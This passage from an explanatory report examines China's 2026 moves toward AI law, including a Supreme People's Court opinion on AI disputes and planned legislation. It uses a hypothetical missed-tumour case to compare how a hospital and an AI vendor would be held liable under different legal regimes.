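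The Supreme People's Court was drafting guidance on AI disputes by April, according to Cao (2026), in *China’s supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*, and issued 24 articles of it on September 7. Cheng Zijiao (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, notes that judges cannot refuse a case on the grounds that no AI law exists. Under the court's opinion, a chatbot provider need not predict every infringing answer, but must act once the rights holder notifies it. Developers who release code modules free and open source, and disclose their functions and safety risks, may avoid liability altogether.

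The opinion is more concrete than anything in Jiang's abstracts. It comes from his former court, but neither Cao nor Cheng connects him with the drafting in their coverage.

The strongest official statement came on November 3, 2026, from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. She said that China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). She also promised faster work on laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle. The government therefore seems to want both a general law and narrow ones. The life-cycle norms would suit Jiang and Liu, but they do not propose separate safety standards.

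The promised law did not appear in the following weeks. On November 4 the legislature's leaders sent the Standing Committee a group of drafts on subjects including water, Antarctica and cross-border corruption. The only AI item listed in Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026) is an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. On November 26 the National Data Administration asked for comments on draft opinions on data for AI, which are a policy document rather than a statute. Their twelve measures cover matters such as lawful training data and liability for data transfers, according to Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026).

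### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital's AI software marks a patient's chest scan as clear and the doctor agrees. Eight months later, another hospital finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan, and the delay has made it much harder to treat.

Under the Scholars' Draft, the software would probably count as critical AI because of its effect on patients' lives. The vendor should have registered it and assessed its risks every year. The doctor could use its output only as a reference, so simply blaming the software would be a weak defence for the hospital.

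The patient could ask the vendor for an explanation and then sue. The vendor would have to pay unless it proved it was not at fault. The hospital, as the user, would also be liable if it had been careless, for example if the doctor never looked at the scan. If the vendor had known about a serious safety risk and ignored it, the patient might also receive punitive damages. If the vendor or the hospital had insured the software, the patient could claim from the insurer. The draft gives no formula for dividing compensation between a vendor and a hospital that were both careless. Cheng Ying would leave liability for medical AI to a separate law for that industry.

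At present the patient would rely mainly on the Civil Code. A hospital must pay if its staff were at fault, and a patient harmed by a defective medical device can claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital. If the software counts as a medical device, the patient does not have to prove that the vendor was careless but must prove that the software was defective, which may be just as difficult. One missed tumour does not prove a defect, since good doctors also miss some.

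Under the supreme court's 2026 opinion, if the vendor refused without good reason to hand over its test records, the court could accept the patient's claim that the records were unfavourable to the vendor. But liability under the opinion depends on fault, as the law professor Shen Weixing explained in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). The patient would not get the Scholars' Draft's general presumption against the vendor.

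Jiang and Liu do not discuss such a case in their abstract, so this account of what full-cycle review would add is an inference. The Scholars' Draft already requires a new assessment when a product changes significantly. But the software may have failed because the hospital bought a new scanner that produced slightly different images. In that case the software itself would not have changed, and the vendor might not have looked at it again until the next annual assessment. Full-cycle review could require the hospital to test the software whenever its equipment or mix of patients changed, and to stop using it if it missed too many tumours.

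Those tests might have caught the problem before this patient's scan. If they did not, the court could use the records to establish what the hospital knew and when. A hospital that had tested the software carefully could also use them to show more easily that it was not at fault, and the patient might then have to recover all compensation from the vendor.
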